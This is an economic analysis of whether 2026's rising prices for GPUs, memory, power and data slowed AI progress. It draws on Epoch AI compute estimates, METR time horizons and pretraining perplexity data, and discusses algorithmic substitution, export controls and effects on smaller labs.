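Bundling hides the price of data even when a company publishes the total value of a deal. News Corp's deal with OpenAI includes credits for using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's agreement with Axios paid for four local newsrooms, as Digiday noted. If a $50 million package includes $10 million of credits that cost the AI company only $3 million to honour, the company spends $43 million. Meta's purchase of 49 percent of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion in 2025 is an even weaker indicator of the price of data, since Meta also acquired a share of the whole business.

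Data licensing fees can show that a buyer valued a package enough to pay for it, and roughly which kinds of data buyers pay for. To detect growing scarcity, an analyst would need to compare fees from the same seller licensing the same rights more than once. Axel Springer's reported three-year agreement with OpenAI dates from December 2023, so a renewal could soon allow this comparison if the companies disclose the fee and do not change what it covers.

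## Whether input prices rose before AI progress slowed

GPU-hours and memory became much more expensive in 2026, PJM's capacity price stayed at its cap, and data licensing fees did not clearly rise. Expensive inputs do not necessarily slow AI progress, so to see whether these did, we have to compare their prices with how much computing AI companies obtained and how fast their models improved.

If a limit on an input slows AI progress, three things should happen in order:

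1. The input's price rises.
2. The quantity does not respond. It grows no faster than before, although sellers could earn more by supplying more.
3. After a delay, AI systems improve more slowly.

The second condition separates a lasting limit from an ordinary shortage, in which quasi-rents pay for new capacity until the price falls. The third is necessary because companies may find a way around the limit. The delay could be a year or more, since a company has to install machines and train a model on them before anyone can test the result.

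### How much computing there was

The research group Epoch AI publishes many of the public estimates of AI computing capacity. The table includes figures from two of its publications, *AI chip production* and *Largest data center compute*.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | Since 2022 |
| Computing power added each quarter | About 6-fold | 2023 |
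| Computing power added each quarter | About 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold a year | Since August 2024 |
| Computing used to train a leading language model | About 5-fold a year | Since 2020 |

The last row is the least certain, because AI companies rarely disclose how much computing a training run used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models had typically been too high.

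Counting chips understates the growth in computing power, because each generation is more powerful than the last. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

When prices are rising, growth in spending overstates growth in the amount of computing bought. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing grew fourfold a year. If the company paid 40 percent more per unit than a year earlier, four times the spending bought only about 2.9 times as much computing.

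### The shortage of 2023

H100 rental rates peaked at close to $8 an hour in 2023. The chip was new, so there is no earlier rate to compare this with, but customers were paying far more than they would a year later. In response, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold that year, and rental rates then fell for two years.

AI progress sped up in 2024, when models should have been disappointing if the shortage had slowed progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. One of the four measures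 in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* showed no acceleration, but a slowdown would be hard to find in any of them. The 2023 shortage therefore meets only the first condition.

Progress in pretraining was slow in the years that followed, and GPU rates did not predict this. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same score. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

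*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the flat stretch to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. If that is right, the obstacle was technique, and there was no reason for it to raise GPU prices, because a company that cannot make good use of a larger training run has less reason to rent GPUs for one.

### The price rise of 2026

GPU rental rates rose from late 2025 until the autumn of 2026, so the first condition holds for this episode too, despite the price cuts in November.

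The second condition also seems to hold, at least in the short run. Computing capacity grew a great deal, but there is no sign that higher prices made it grow faster. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Epoch AI estimated that it grew 2.6-fold over a more recent year. Quarterly additions may even have grown more slowly towards the end of the period, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and suggested that it might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Chip and memory factories take years to build, so higher rental rates cannot quickly produce many more GPUs.

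The third condition fails on every measure of progress considered here. The evaluation group METR tracks time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the longest horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

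That is roughly 110 days, longer than the 89 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January. The two figures do not show that progress slowed, because METR again used new, harder tasks in November, and the choice of tasks can account for a difference of this size. In the January revision, new tasks changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Pretraining improved abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a small amount of text.

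Some broader indexes of capability do not show the same acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The size of the acceleration is therefore uncertain, but the disagreement is over whether progress sped up or stayed steady, not whether it slowed.

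The cost of reaching a given benchmark score also kept falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated the decline at about 13-fold a year. At that pace, about three months of improvement would offset a doubling of GPU rates. The rate of decline varies greatly by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

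### Faster progress under a shortage

Prices and progress can rise together if demand grows faster than supply. A supply failure alone would have left AI companies with less computing than they had planned to use, and probably with slower progress. In 2026 they had far more computing than the year before and still bid up its price, partly because better models make computing more valuable. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

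Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to compare supply with demand directly. Its researchers calculated how many tokens per second all Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and found that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens AI companies processed was growing about tenfold a year, so the researchers expected a shortage of computing for large models and higher prices for those models' tokens.

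Customers cannot use more tokens than companies produce, so if usage really grew tenfold, production did too, probably because many of the tokens came from smaller or more efficient models. The 3.4-fold figure excludes those gains because it is calculated for a fixed model. The gap between the two growth rates is therefore a rough sign of pressure on large models and does not measure unmet demand. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens.

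AI can progress quickly even while limited by computing. After the November price cuts, small customers were still paying about four times the estimated break-even rate for Blackwell GPUs, so the constraint was still binding. Companies were also rationing their own products. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* says that OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora partly to free up computing.

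Suppose that progress depends on computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. In the first year, a company's computing grows fourfold and its efficiency threefold, for a combined gain of 12-fold. In the second, a shortage limits the growth in computing to 2.5-fold, but efficiency improves sixfold, so the combined gain is 15-fold. Without the shortage, computing would have grown fourfold again and the gain would have been 24-fold. A capability index would show that progress sped up, but not that the shortage had limited it.

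The test therefore detects a limit only once it outweighs everything else that affects progress. The 2026 result is also provisional, because companies would mostly have used the machines they could not get that autumn to train models for release in 2027.

### Better algorithms as a substitute

Efficient algorithms get more out of the same inputs, as flotation did in copper mining. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its published summary, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

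In October 2026, Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, so Google's account is not entirely settled.

Each company may be right about its own situation. Google designs its own chips, and shipments of those chips were growing fast. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so it has more reason to economise when rental rates rise.

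Better algorithms can replace only some computing, partly because researchers need computing to find them. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if AI tools made researchers 1.6 times as productive, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because other inputs, especially computing, would not have grown to match.

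Some algorithms also improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, described a hypothetical method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If a shortage stopped training runs from growing, gains of this kind would shrink. Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

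Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress could continue without better pretraining. Ivanov compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, while holding their pretraining score constant. Their capabilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. The result may not apply to the leading closed models. Progress without better pretraining also uses a lot of computing, for reinforcement learning and long answers.

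Nobody knows how much the next algorithm will save or what it will cost to find, so better algorithms are not a backstop in Nordhaus's sense.

### Who goes without

Time horizons and capability indexes track the best models, so they cannot show whether a shortage is holding back everyone else. The leading companies can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, and Epoch AI found that the top AI labs still did not use most of that stock.

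Suppose the leading labs use 40 percent of the total supply of an input, and their use grows fourfold a year while the supply grows threefold. After three years they would need about 95 percent of it. Until then, their models could keep improving on schedule while other users' share shrank. A slowdown in the leading models would therefore come late in the shortage.

American export controls restrict which chips Chinese labs can buy or rent, a limit that money alone cannot remove. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest Chinese AI data centres, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Trade records suggest that some buyers evade the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

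The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres tightened this limit on computing. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in those data centres. This is the clearest case of a lab expecting limited computing to slow its progress. Yet the rule also frees GPUs for other customers, which pushes rental rates down, so anyone watching only those rates would think a shortage was easing.

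So far the effect on Chinese models has been hard to see. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to how Chinese labs are doing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months since January, slightly wider than in October 2025. These figures predate the November rule.

Chips are available to small companies and universities but may be too expensive for them. At the B200 rates in SemiAnalysis' index, a university group with a $100,000 grant could have rented one B200 for about 27,000 hours in April but only 15,000 in early December, or 44 percent fewer. The group might run fewer experiments or use smaller models, and no benchmark of the best models would measure that change.

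Customers can also get worse service at the same price. Alderson found in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that one of Alibaba Cloud's models produced about 6 tokens a second for the typical user. Epoch AI had assumed that the slowest speed users find acceptable is 35 tokens a second. Four months earlier, the head of Alibaba Cloud had said the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with demand.

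### Forecasts of progress from prices

No one appears to have published a forecast of a slowdown in AI progress based on input prices. Todd came closest in the spring of 2026, but took rising prices as a sign that progress was speeding up.

Todd argued that the price of computing should approach the value of the work it can do. An H100 then rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, while an American white-collar worker earned about $50 an hour. If AI workers became as capable as people, companies would bid up the rental rate. The price of computing had usually fallen about 30 percent a year, but it had risen 30 percent over the previous four months, to about 46 percent above its usual path. Todd called a continued rise a key indicator of a near-term takeoff, meaning a rapid acceleration as AI speeds up AI research, but said the increase might be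 a blip caused by popular new coding tools.

Prices kept rising until the autumn, and AI progress stayed fast. This mildly supports Todd's view, but it is only one episode, and supply problems had also pushed prices up. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch made the reverse inference, using growth in capacity and usage to predict token prices.

On Todd's reasoning, the GPU price cuts of November 2026 are a small sign that AI's economic value is growing more slowly than buyers had expected. If the earlier high rates instead reflected a limit on supply, the cuts mean that the limit is easing and progress could speed up.
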